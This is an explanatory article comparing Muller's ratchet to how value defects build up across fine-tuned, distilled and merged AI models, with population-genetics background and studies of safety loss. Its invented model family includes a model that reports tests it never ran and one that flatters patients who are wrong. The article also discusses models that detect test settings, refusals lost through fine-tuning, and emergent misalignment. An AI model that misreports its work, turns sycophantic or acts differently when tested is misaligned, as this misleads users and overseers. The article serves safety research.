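# Muller's ratchet and model merging in AI lineages

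## Model lineages, merging and the comparison with heredity

Muller's ratchet is the stepwise, irreversible build-up of harmful mutations in a finite population that reproduces without sex. The geneticist Hermann Muller described it in 1964. A child with a single parent inherits all of that parent's mutations and may add some of its own, so later generations ordinarily can't return to having fewer mutations. Sexual reproduction makes this possible, because a child can inherit a sound copy of one gene from its mother and a sound copy of another from its father.

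AI developers now build many of their models from earlier ones. They train a copy further, train a new model on an old one's answers, or average the numbers inside several models, which is called merging. A flaw in one model's behaviour can therefore spread to models that other people build from it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to these families of models, comparing retraining on a single parent to asexual reproduction and merging to sex. By this analogy, flaws in a model's values might build up along a chain of models as mutations do, and merging might clear them out. Neither follows automatically, because models do not copy themselves or combine with one another the way organisms do.

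### How developers make one model from another

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts these weights example by example to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage alone, pre-training on billions or trillions of examples, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations can afford this, and those that can have good reason not to repeat it for every update.

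The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical questions. Researchers call the child's weights minus the parent's weights a task vector.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant that uses fewer resources. It leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The weights are stored in large tables, and the adapter expresses the change to a table as the product of two thin ones. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, whose thin tables are 16 numbers wide, holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Gilestro likens the base model to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's margin notes.

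In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The student does not need the teacher's weights and can be a smaller network with a different design. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Developers also use distillation in alignment, the training meant to bring a model's behaviour into line with human intentions. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models had generated more than 98% of the alignment data.

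Merging needs no further training at all. In its plainest form a developer takes two models of identical design, A and B, and sets every weight of the new model halfway between theirs:

merged weights = ½ (weights of A) + ½ (weights of B)

The units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks trained from different random starts can compute much the same thing with their units arranged differently, and averaging their weights combines unrelated parts. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why related models avoid this problem. Models fine-tuned from one parent keep the parent's arrangement of units and usually stay close to its weights. For two trained models, the average's error exceeds the mean of the two models' errors by at most (L/8) × d², where d is the distance between their weights and L measures how sharply the error can curve.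 Close relatives can therefore be merged with little increase in overall error, though the bound does not determine which of their behaviours survive.

Developers merge models hoping to combine their skills. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a model specialized in mathematics with one specialized in acting as an agent, using a method more elaborate than a plain average. The merged model did well at both mathematics and web shopping tasks.

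An invented family of seven models illustrates all these routes.

| Model | Parent or parents | Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | pre-training | continues any text |
| Trunk | Root | fine-tuning on instructions | helps users, declines dangerous requests, corrects mistakes |
| Medic-1 | Trunk | fine-tuning on medical questions | knows more medicine, declines dangerous requests less often |
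| Medic-2 | Medic-1 | fine-tuning on replies that patients rated highly | writes warmly, agrees with patients who are wrong |
| Coder | Trunk | LoRA adapter trained on programming | writes better code, reports tests as passed that it never ran |
| Pupil | Medic-2 | distillation into a smaller network | unknown until someone tests it |
| Blend | Medic-2 and Coder | plain average of weights | unknown until someone tests it |

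The chain from Root through Trunk, Medic-1 and Medic-2 to Pupil is a lineage because each model derives from the weights or output of the one before. Real lineages can be as deep. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members across five generations.

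### Mutation, drift and sex

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA sequence. Mutations in eggs and sperm can pass to offspring, while those in other body cells cannot, according to the glossary entry *Mutation* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Selection, as described in NHGRI's *Evolution*, is the tendency of individuals better adapted to their surroundings to leave more offspring, so that their variants become more common.

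Chance also affects which traits are inherited. NHGRI's *Genetic Drift* defines drift as random fluctuation in how common a version of a gene is, and it mainly affects small, isolated populations. Distillation has a rough counterpart. If a teacher shows some behaviour in one answer out of every thousand, and the student trains on 500 answers, there is a 61% chance that none of those answers shows it.

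In asexual reproduction, a child inherits a copy of one parent's whole genome, plus any new mutations. Sexual reproduction allows recombination, which gives the child some genes from each parent.

*A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (2026) analyses a model in which a population of fixed size reproduces at random and every mutation is harmful. Selection favours the individuals with the fewest mutations, but there may be only a few of them, and by chance they may leave no offspring free of new mutations. Once every individual carries at least one mutation, the ratchet has "clicked". Recombination can lower the mutation load, which is the fitness a population loses to its harmful mutations, and according to *Existence, uniqueness and moment bounds for a spatial model of Muller's ratchet* (2026), it prevents further clicks. Muller proposed the ratchet to explain why sex evolved.

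### What counts as a value defect

A value defect is a heritable change in a model's behaviour away from the values its developers intended. Three models in the invented family each have one. Medic-1 has lost some of its refusals. Medic-2 has become sycophantic, meaning it flatters or validates users even when this gives them false or harmful information. Coder deceives its users about its own work.

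If a user tricks Trunk into one dangerous answer, the lapse is not heritable, because Trunk's weights haven't changed and the next conversation starts afresh. Similarly, a mutation in a skin cell is not passed on to offspring. The parallel fails if somebody trains a student model on such answers, because the student can then learn to give them itself.

Value defects differ from lost capabilities. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. If Medic-2 can no longer calculate the right dose of a drug, it has lost a capability. If it can calculate the dose but confirms the patient's wrong guess, it has a value defect, which a pharmacology exam might not reveal. The two can be hard to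 tell apart from outside. A model that answers a dangerous chemical question may appear to have lost its tendency to refuse when it has lost the ability to recognise the danger.

What counts as a defect depends on whose intentions are the standard. A developer who deliberately removes refusals to build a tool for testing other systems has not introduced a defect by the developer's own standard. Value defects can also be hard to detect. According to the report, models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a good test result before release is weaker evidence than it seems.

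The comparison with heredity then depends on whether value defects accumulate irreversibly along a lineage, and whether merging removes them or spreads them. If defects do accumulate this way, Medic-2 keeps the damage of Medic-1, adds its own, and passes both to Pupil.

The arithmetic of the plain average is a starting point for the second question. Blend's weights are Trunk's plus half of Medic-2's changes from Trunk and half of Coder's, so each parent's damaging changes are halved. But halving a change in the weights may not halve its effect on behaviour. Blend might refuse dangerous requests and report its tests honestly, or it might both flatter patients and lie about code. In the second case, merging would have carried each parent's defects into a line that was free of them.

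### Who has drawn the comparison, and how far it reaches

Researchers described model merging in biological terms before anyone applied those terms to values. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared repeated merging to biological evolution and used how closely models were related to decide which ones to merge next. Laufer and colleagues compared family trees of fine-tuned models to asexual reproduction. They suggested that merges could be seen as sexual reproduction with two or more parents, but left the genetics of merges to others, partly because merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of offspring.

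Laufer and colleagues also found that fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which weakens the analogy. Random mutations would take each sibling in a different direction, leaving it closer to the parent than to the other sibling. Developers instead change models in directions they prefer, and many prefer the same ones. The study compared licences, languages and other entries in the models' public descriptions, so it does not show that siblings share value defects. If they did, merging them would be a poor remedy, since neither could supply what the other had lost.

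Some doubt that machine learning has any counterpart to recombination. Elmore, in an online discussion of natural selection and AI, argues that recombination depends on matching copies of each chromosome, both within the organism and across the population, and that a network's parameters have nothing like this. The objection is strong for networks with unrelated origins but weaker for siblings such as Medic-2 and Coder because, as Song and Zheng explain, a shared parent gives the units in each position related roles. Even between siblings, averaging differs from biological recombination because it blends the parents' values at every position instead of passing on a gene intact from one parent or the other.

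Harmful changes have been easier to study than sexual recombination. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares alterations to network designs with mutations in organisms ranging from RNA viruses to humans, and reports that a larger fraction of changes is harmful in more optimised systems of both kinds. Results for Mamba, a young family of designs, were mixed. The findings concern network designs, not the behaviour of trained networks.

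*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) came closer to the ratchet, apparently independently of Gilestro. Hintze let populations of 100 tiny language models, each starting from an ancestor with 10,761 weights, copy their own weights with random alterations. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The share of models still able to copy themselves fell, and it fell faster at higher rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Hintze identifies this as mutational meltdown, a process known from small asexual populations, in which harmful mutations arrive faster than selection removes them. Twelve populations survived at that rate because a mutation had disabled the step that altered the weights, so they made exact copies from then on.

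Those twelve populations illustrate a difference between models and organisms. Copying a weight file introduces no mutations, so a model lineage cannot decay through copying alone; something has to change the weights or train a new network between generations. Hintze also followed a lineage that carried 100 written facts that selection ignored. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the lineage answered 84 of the 100 questions. A developer who chooses among models by their mathematics scores may likewise leave honesty untested and free to drift. However, this is an inference from very small models altered at random, whereas fine-tuning changes weights in a direction set by its training data.

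Gilestro's framework, published in September 2026, is the most developed version of the comparison. He represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability of appearing in its output. When a rare item disappears from every model in a population, no copy remains from which to rebuild it, and he likens this permanent loss to a click of the ratchet. Gilestro states in his table of correspondences that his simulation reproduces the irreversibility but that "the mutational mechanism of the ratchet is not modelled". Among value defects, lost refusals resemble vanished items, so his account of loss could apply to them fairly directly. Sycophancy and deception are behaviours that a lineage acquires, which makes them closer to new harmful mutations, and he did not model how those accumulate.

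His traits are also mostly capabilities. The definition of an item includes "a mode of behaviour", so a value could in principle count as one. In the experiments on language models, though, an automatic checker marked answers right or wrong on tasks such as arithmetic, puzzles and reading comprehension. None of these experiments measured whether a model refused, flattered or deceived.

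## How Muller's ratchet works and what stops it

Gilestro's simulation leaves out the harmful mutations that drive Muller's ratchet in organisms. Since the 1960s, geneticists have studied how these mutations accumulate. Their theory gives fairly exact conditions for that accumulation, so it also indicates what one would have to measure in a lineage of models before calling its decline a ratchet.

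In his 1964 account, Muller wrote that an asexual population has "a kind of ratchet mechanism", meaning that none of its lines can ever carry fewer mutations than its least-mutated line carries now. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, a book chapter by the biologist Curtis Lively, quotes the sentence and explains why only the loss of the least-mutated class tends to last. Bad luck can wipe out the most-mutated individuals as easily as the least-mutated ones. New mutations in the second-worst class soon replace the worst class, but only a reverse mutation, which undoes an earlier one, can replace the best.

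The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein named the ratchet ten years later. While reviewing a controversy over whether recombination gives a species any evolutionary advantage, he found that theorists who modelled finite populations saw an advantage and those who modelled infinite ones did not. The ratchet depends on chance losses, which an infinite population never suffers. Felsenstein's computer simulations confirmed that the ratchet was real.

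### Haigh's model

Haigh (1978), in *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population*, turned the idea into a model with three quantities. N is the number of individuals, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, and s is the share of fitness that each mutation costs. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, set out what happens in each generation:

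1. Each of the N new individuals picks one parent at random from the old generation. A parent with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)^k, and fitter parents have proportionally better odds.
2. The child inherits all k of the parent's mutations.
3. The child gains a random number of new mutations, U on average.

Every mutation in the model is harmful, all cost the same, and none ever reverses.

Selection lowers the average number of mutations, and new mutations raise it. In a very large population, the two balance when the average is U/s. If U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, that average is 5. Selection favours parents with fewer mutations, so those that leave offspring carry 4.9 on average. New mutations add 0.1, which brings the average back to 5.

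Individuals differ around this average. Their mutation counts follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that counts of independent rare events take, and in that distribution the share of individuals with no mutations is e^(−U/s). The least-loaded class therefore holds about

n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

individuals. With N = 10,000, this gives 10,000 × e^(−5), or about 67. Some 337 individuals carry one mutation, and about 1,755 carry five.

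The number of mutation-free individuals stays at 67 on average. The population's mean fitness is about 0.905, so a mutation-free individual with fitness 1 leaves about 1.105 offspring. About 90.5% of these have no new mutations, which leaves almost exactly one mutation-free child per mutation-free parent. The actual number typically varies by about eight from one generation to the next, and these chance deviations can add up over many generations until the class is empty, which is called a click of the ratchet.

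The individuals with one mutation are now the best in the population. In Haigh's account, this class starts with about 339 members in the example, but it shrinks because it no longer gains members through mutation from a fitter class. After about 80 generations it has roughly 107 members, and from then on its size changes randomly, as that of the old best class did. The whole distribution has moved up by one mutation, and mean fitness settles 2% lower.

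Lively's chapter redraws one of Haigh's simulations, with 100,000 individuals, U = 0.2 and s = 0.02. The least-loaded class held only about five individuals. The ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations. At the end, the least-loaded class carried four more mutations and again held about five individuals.

After a click, individuals may carry different extra mutations, so recombination could still recreate the lost class. But Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1997), in *Rapid fixation of deleterious alleles can be caused by Muller's ratchet*, argue that each click in an asexual population causes one particular harmful mutation to become fixed, meaning that every individual comes to carry it. After that, no member of the population has a sound copy of that gene for recombination to use.

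### Why milder mutations can do more lasting damage

If each mutation in the example reduced fitness by half as much, with s at 0.01 instead of 0.02, the average number of mutations would double to 10. The expected size of the least-loaded class would shrink to 10,000 × e^(−10), or 0.45, so the population would usually have no mutation-free individuals. It would need about 1.5 million members, instead of 10,000, to keep 67 of them.

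Before any click, halving the harm per mutation, s, does not change mean fitness. Krug (2018) points out in *Population Genetics and Evolution* that the mutation load at balance does not depend on s. Milder mutations each do less harm, but selection removes them more slowly, so more of them are present at any time. The two effects cancel, and mean fitness is about 0.905 in both cases. However, the population with milder mutations has almost no individuals in its best class, so it loses that class more easily.

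This reasoning has a limit, since each click reduces fitness by only s. Mutations with no effect on fitness do no damage however many accumulate, and lethal ones never accumulate because their carriers leave no offspring. In *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, Baake and Gabriel review models of populations that can die out and report that extinction comes several orders of magnitude sooner at an intermediate value of s than at other values.

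By analogy, the value defects most likely to accumulate in a lineage of models are those too slight to affect which model a developer keeps. A medical model that helped anyone make a poison would probably fail its release tests. One that agreed with mistaken patients slightly more often than its parent did might pass and become the parent of the next model. Estimating this risk with Haigh's formula would require measuring how often such defects arise and how strongly developers select against each one.

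### How fast the ratchet clicks

Haigh regarded n₀ as the most important quantity and concluded that mutations accumulate very slowly when it is 25 or more. For n₀ between one and 25, his simulations suggested that the time between clicks rises in proportion to n₀. Later work found that two populations with equally large best classes can lose them at very different rates, because s also determines how strongly selection rebuilds a class that has shrunk. *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013) reports that clicks become exponentially rare as the product of n₀ and s grows.

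Etheridge and colleagues combine the three quantities of the model differently, in a number they call γ:

γ = U / (s × ln(N × U))

By their rule of thumb, clicks are exponentially rare when γ is below 0.5, moderately frequent between 0.5 and 1, and very frequent above 1. In their simulations, the behaviour changes sharply around 0.5. The table applies both measures to a population of 10,000 with U = 0.1.

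| Cost per mutation (s) | Average mutations (U/s) | Least-loaded class (n₀) | n₀ × s | γ | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1,353 | 68 | 0.29 | exponentially rare |
| 0.02 | 5 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.72 | moderately frequent |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 1.45 | very frequent |

A class of 67 is well above Haigh's threshold of 25, but by both later measures it offers only modest protection. When s is 0.01, separate clicks are hard to distinguish. The population never has time to settle between them, and its distribution of mutations moves almost continuously towards higher numbers. *The traveling wave approach to asexual evolution* (2007) covers this case, which arises roughly when ln N is smaller than U/s.

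Nobody has found an exact formula for the click rate, even in this simple model, partly because of a delay that *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012) analyses. When the best class shrinks by chance, it contributes fewer descendants to the rest of the population, which eventually becomes less fit too. The best class then faces weaker competition and can recover. But the drop in fitness takes time to spread through the less fit classes, and this delay speeds up the ratchet because the best class may die out in the meantime.

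### What the ratchet needs, and what stops it

The ratchet needs a finite population, few reverse mutations, no recombination, and selection too weak to protect the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations. Changing any of these conditions can slow it, and some changes stop it.

A larger population slows the ratchet a great deal, because n₀ grows in proportion to N and the waiting time can grow exponentially. But *Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that in a standard version of the model the ratchet is certain to click eventually, whatever the population size. Krug notes that when individuals compete only with their neighbours, fitness can decline at a constant rate even in a very large population, provided harmful mutations are frequent enough.

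Stronger selection helps by keeping the best class large, as the first row of the table shows. Real mutations also vary in their effects, and in the models that Baake and Gabriel review, this variation slows the ratchet considerably but does not halt it. One mutation's harm may also depend on which others are present. This is called epistasis, and it can change the ratchet's pace.

Reverse mutations can stop the ratchet, although they hardly matter at first. While only a few sites in a long genome are damaged, a new mutation almost never repairs one. As damage spreads, repairs become more likely. So do compensatory mutations, which offset harm at one site through a change at another. In population-genetic models that include either kind, fitness falls for a while and then levels off where losses and gains balance. A population that starts below this level climbs towards it. Whether decline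 in nature is endless or bounded therefore depends on how common such beneficial mutations are, which Baake and Gabriel leave as an open question. AI developers don't have to wait for a lucky change, because they can train a model to recover a behaviour it has lost.

Recombination can stop the ratchet even when it is rare. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models plants that mostly make seeds without fertilisation, in a population of 1,000 with U = 1.116. Without recombination, the ratchet would click once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the harm per mutation (s) and the formula used for the estimate. With a recombination rate of 6%, the least-loaded class reappears within one generation. Removing nearly all the mutated plants takes much longer, about 138 generations when s is 1 and 246 when s is 0.212, because selection still has to spread the healthier plants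 through the population, and it works more slowly when each mutation is less harmful.

Bacteria reproduce by dividing, but many can also take up pieces of DNA from their surroundings. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* finds in simulations that this uptake can rescue a population from the ratchet, even when the DNA comes from dead cells.

### Mutational meltdown

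Haigh's model keeps the population size N constant however unfit the individuals become. That is reasonable as long as parents produce more viable offspring than the environment can support. Once fitness falls too low for that, the population begins to shrink. A smaller population has a smaller best class, so the ratchet clicks faster, which lowers fitness and shrinks the population again. This feedback is called mutational meltdown. Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel first modelled it in 1990, and Hintze identified it in his populations of self-copying language models.

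*Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* gives a formula for how many clicks it takes to start a meltdown. If R is the largest number of offspring an individual can effectively produce, then

clicks before meltdown = ln(1/R) / ln(1 − s)

With R = 10 and s = 0.02, the answer is about 114 clicks, which would take about 11,400 generations at the pace of Haigh's simulation, one click per 100 generations. Halving s to 0.01 doubles the number to about 229, but the clicks also come much faster.

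Small sexual populations can also melt down. Baake and Gabriel cite models in which sexual populations of up to about 1,000 individuals are in danger. An earlier result put the limit at 100. Critics attributed the difference to that result's simulations, which did not let population size respond to fitness.

### Laboratory experiments

A large population could take longer than any experiment to lose its best class, so researchers make the population very small. Novella (2016) describes the usual method for viruses, called plaque-to-plaque passage. A researcher spreads viruses thinly over a layer of host cells. Each virus that infects a cell multiplies and leaves a visible spot, or plaque, containing its descendants. The researcher picks one plaque at random to start the next round, so every virus in that round descends from a single individual and inherits its mutations. Some selection remains,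 because viruses too weak to form a plaque never get picked.

In 1990 Lin Chao reported such an experiment on φ6, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. RNA mutates much faster than DNA. He followed 20 lineages and found a significant loss of fitness. Beneficial, reverse and compensatory mutations did not stop the decline over the range he observed. The number of lineages mattered because, as Novella explains, mutations arise at random and nobody can predict the outcome for any one lineage. Other researchers repeated the experiment with many viruses and got similar results.

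Clarke, Duarte and colleagues (1993), in *Genetic bottlenecks and population passages cause profound fitness differences in RNA viruses*, ruled out low temperature as an alternative explanation for the fitness loss. Some mutant viruses grow at 32 °C but not at 37 °C, so passages at 32 °C might have let the viruses accumulate damage that warmer conditions would have removed. The researchers repeated the passages at 37 °C, and fitness still fell.

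In 1996, Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes extended the evidence to an organism with DNA and a more typical mutation rate, the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. They grew 444 lineages asexually under strong drift for about 1,700 generations. About 1% of the lineages grew noticeably more slowly by the end. The effect was much weaker than in viruses, but growth rate is a coarse measure, so slight damage could have gone undetected.

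These experiments may not demonstrate the ratchet. In Haigh's model, selection protects the best class until chance eliminates it, but a population reduced to one individual has no best class to protect. Baake and Gabriel, citing the geneticist Brian Charlesworth, advise against calling this extreme case Muller's ratchet because they think it shows only that harmful mutations occur. They add that viruses also lose fitness in experiments where the population shrinks less severely. Those experiments come closer to Haigh's model.

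The same objection applies to many lineages of AI models. A developer who fine-tunes one model, keeps the result and fine-tunes it again is also working with a population of one. If value defects accumulated along that chain, this would show that fine-tuning causes defects and that the developer did not remove them, but not that a better class of models had existed alongside the others and been lost by chance.

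### How much the ratchet matters in nature

The simple model predicts that asexual lineages should not last long. Baake and Gabriel report that most survive for between 10,000 and 100,000 generations, with surprisingly little variation, which fits the prediction. But a few are very old, including bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in harsh conditions. Baake and Gabriel suggest that these conditions might make each mutation harmful enough for selection to remove it, but they call this speculation and allow for other explanations. In long experiments with viruses, some populations die out, according to Novella, while others stabilise in fitness and persist for long periods.

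The Amazon molly, an all-female fish, poses a similar puzzle. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* estimates how long the species should survive under realistic population sizes, mutation rates and levels of harm per mutation. Under most of the combinations that put it at risk, the species should already be extinct, given its estimated age. Either some of the estimates are wrong or something is slowing the ratchet. Compensatory mutations could be slowing it, as could occasional undamaged DNA from males of related sexual species.

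*On the potential for extinction by Muller's Ratchet in Caenorhabditis elegans* reaches a comparable result for a small worm that mostly fertilises itself. Self-fertilisation does little to combine genes from different lineages, so the ratchet can still operate. The worm's measured characteristics are inconsistent with long-term survival by self-fertilisation alone. It may have evolved self-fertilisation recently, or occasional mating with other worms may have kept its mutation load tolerable.

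The ratchet may also be too slow to explain why sex persists. An asexual female can produce twice as many daughters as a sexual female, because half of the sexual female's offspring are sons. In simulations that Lively ran with Steve Howard, an initially rare asexual clone took over the whole population in fewer than 50 generations. The ratchet drove the clone extinct, but only after about 500 generations, when no sexual competitors remained. When the researchers added parasites that adapted to infect the most common genotype, the sexual population survived. Repeated epidemics cut down the clone, each time shrinking the group with the fewest harmful mutations and speeding up the ratchet. Lively writes that nobody yet knows whether parasites and the ratchet reinforce each other in this way in the wild.

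## How fine-tuning chains gain and lose value defects

Haigh's three quantities have counterparts in families of models. N is the number of models that could become parents of the next generation, which is far smaller than the number that exist. Laufer and colleagues report that IBM's base model in the Granite 3.1 family had 18 children. Thirteen were quantizations, copies that store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children.

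U is the average number of new value defects that one fine-tune adds. The third quantity, s, is the share of offspring that a model loses because of one defect. If ten developers would build on a sound medical model but only nine would build on a version with a defect, s is 0.1 for that defect. Developers and users do the selecting, so s depends on whether they notice a defect and mind it, and it is zero for a dangerous defect that nobody notices.

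Selection can remove a defect that leaves a model with far fewer offspring. In the invented family, Coder reports running tests that it never ran. Programmers would find out when their code broke and would switch to a sibling without the fault if one existed.

Unnoticed defects accumulate in a lineage at the rate they arise in each model, however many models there are. Suppose N models each gain U such defects per generation, and all later models eventually descend from one of them. If the defects don't affect selection, each model has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor. Of the N × U new defects in each generation, the lineage therefore keeps N × U × 1/N = U on average. A larger population produces more defects, but each one is proportionally less likely to last.

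This case may be common. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that nothing ensures that anyone evaluates an openly released model's derivatives before people use them, so the original's safety tests become less informative with each generation. The paper does not measure this effect, but Laufer and colleagues offer some indirect support. The average derivative has a public description about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

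Users may also reward a defect, which makes s negative. Patients might prefer Medic-2 because it agrees with them, and developers might then build on it because it is popular. A defect that makes a model 10% more likely to become a parent takes about 48 generations to spread from 1% of models to half of them, while one that doubles the chance takes seven.

Licences may be a rewarded trait. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parents and children and found that 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent. About 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. The researchers suggest market pressure as the cause. They counted developers' licence changes but not how many descendants models had under each licence, so the trend could arise without selection among models. Value defects could spread in the same way,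 since sycophancy can appear in many lineages at once if many developers train their models to sound warm.

### How deep real lineages run

Most public lineages are short. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent on Hugging Face. Their counts of longer chains imply that 21% of those fine-tuned models also had a recorded grandparent, and 6% a great-grandparent. In a count that included merged models, a few lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. These figures depend on developers recording each model's parent, so true lineages may be longer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models produced by two or more rounds of derivation.

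Selection has little time to act in so few generations. Suppose each fine-tune adds one defect on average and each defect reduces a model's offspring by 10%. Under Haigh's rules, a large population would settle at an average of ten defects per model. A family that starts with none would average 1 defect per model after one generation, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three. Without selection, the averages would be 1, 2 and 3. Over three generations, the number of defects therefore depends almost entirely on how many each fine-tune adds.

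### What one fine-tune does to refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary tasks. It answered 66.0% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 mathematics problems, 46.4% after 10,000 programming tasks and 6.2% after 5,000 sentences from film reviews, which it had to label as positive or negative.

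With a tenfold difference between tasks, no single U can describe fine-tuning in general. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), random changes to the weights should rarely damage safety, but the studies it reviews found that fine-tuning damaged it often and quickly. In one, refusals dropped steeply within five training steps. In another, altering a particular 3% of the weights destroyed the model's safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. In Haigh's model, mutations arrive at a fixed rate that the organism does not choose, but much of the damage from fine-tuning depends on the training data, which the developer chooses.

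Chance still has some effect on measured harmfulness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models. Models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes details such as the order of the training examples, received different harmfulness scores. Scores also changed with how randomly a model picked its words. An estimate of U from one training run and one test is therefore unreliable.

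A model can also change internally before its behaviour does. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions. They tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful answers would have taken them. Early in training, this drift grew from 0 to 6, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell to below 1.

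If the same holds across generations, a developer could stop training early, see a good safety score and release a model that is already close to collapse. The next developer's harmless fine-tune would then appear to cause all the damage. Wang and colleagues studied single training runs, so this remains an inference.

Publicly released models seem to lose less than these experiments suggest. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models from two small families on 15 public benchmarks. In the Llama family, eight models scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruction-tuned model used as the reference. One of the eight, the pretrained model from which Meta had made the reference, scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. One derivative scored 6.2 points higher than the reference. In the Qwen family, the four fine-tunes lost no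 safety on average, but they refused harmless requests more often.

These averages give only a rough idea of what happens in public lineages. The researchers picked the models by hand and favoured those with good documentation, whose developers may also have taken more care over safety. They also deliberately included some unsafe models. A Llama derivative altered to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so the safety score may not be very sensitive to that defect.

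### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data. Both the question and the bad content of the answer must lie outside that subject, and a loss of ability must not explain the change. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify if it only gives more bad medical advice.

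Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how often narrow fine-tuning causes broader misalignment. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and trained matching controls on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned than their controls in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and across the models the effect grew with size. Three other models were significantly more misaligned in one run.

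The figure of two in 12 applies to models that researchers deliberately trained on bad code, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. The risk may also be higher for the largest current models, since most of the 12 were much smaller.

Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its control. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding skill. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. Stopping early therefore loses little of the skill, but a developer has to know when to stop, and a test of coding skill alone would not show when.

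A single misalignment rate can hide differences that matter for heredity. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate had quite different mixtures of these behaviours. A descendant could therefore match its parent's overall rate after losing one defect and gaining another.

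### Several fine-tunes in a row

Experiments that measure safety after every fine-tune in a chain are rare. Two from 2026 did so, and neither went beyond five steps.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 five times in a row, on 5,000 examples each time, and repeated the sequence with five random seeds. Their safety score averages three measures: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias.

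| Fine-tune | Safety score afterwards | Points lost | Share of the previous score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 14% |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 21% |
| Programming | 43.6 | 17.9 | 29% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 25% |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 24% |

The losses add up, though they shrink in points after the third step, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the refusal rate nearing a floor of about 20%. As a share of the remaining score, they hardly shrink, since each of the last three fine-tunes removed about a quarter or more. Lost refusals can't explain the whole decline. Refusals make up a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33 points, but it fell by 66.5. The model must also have become less truthful, more biased or both.

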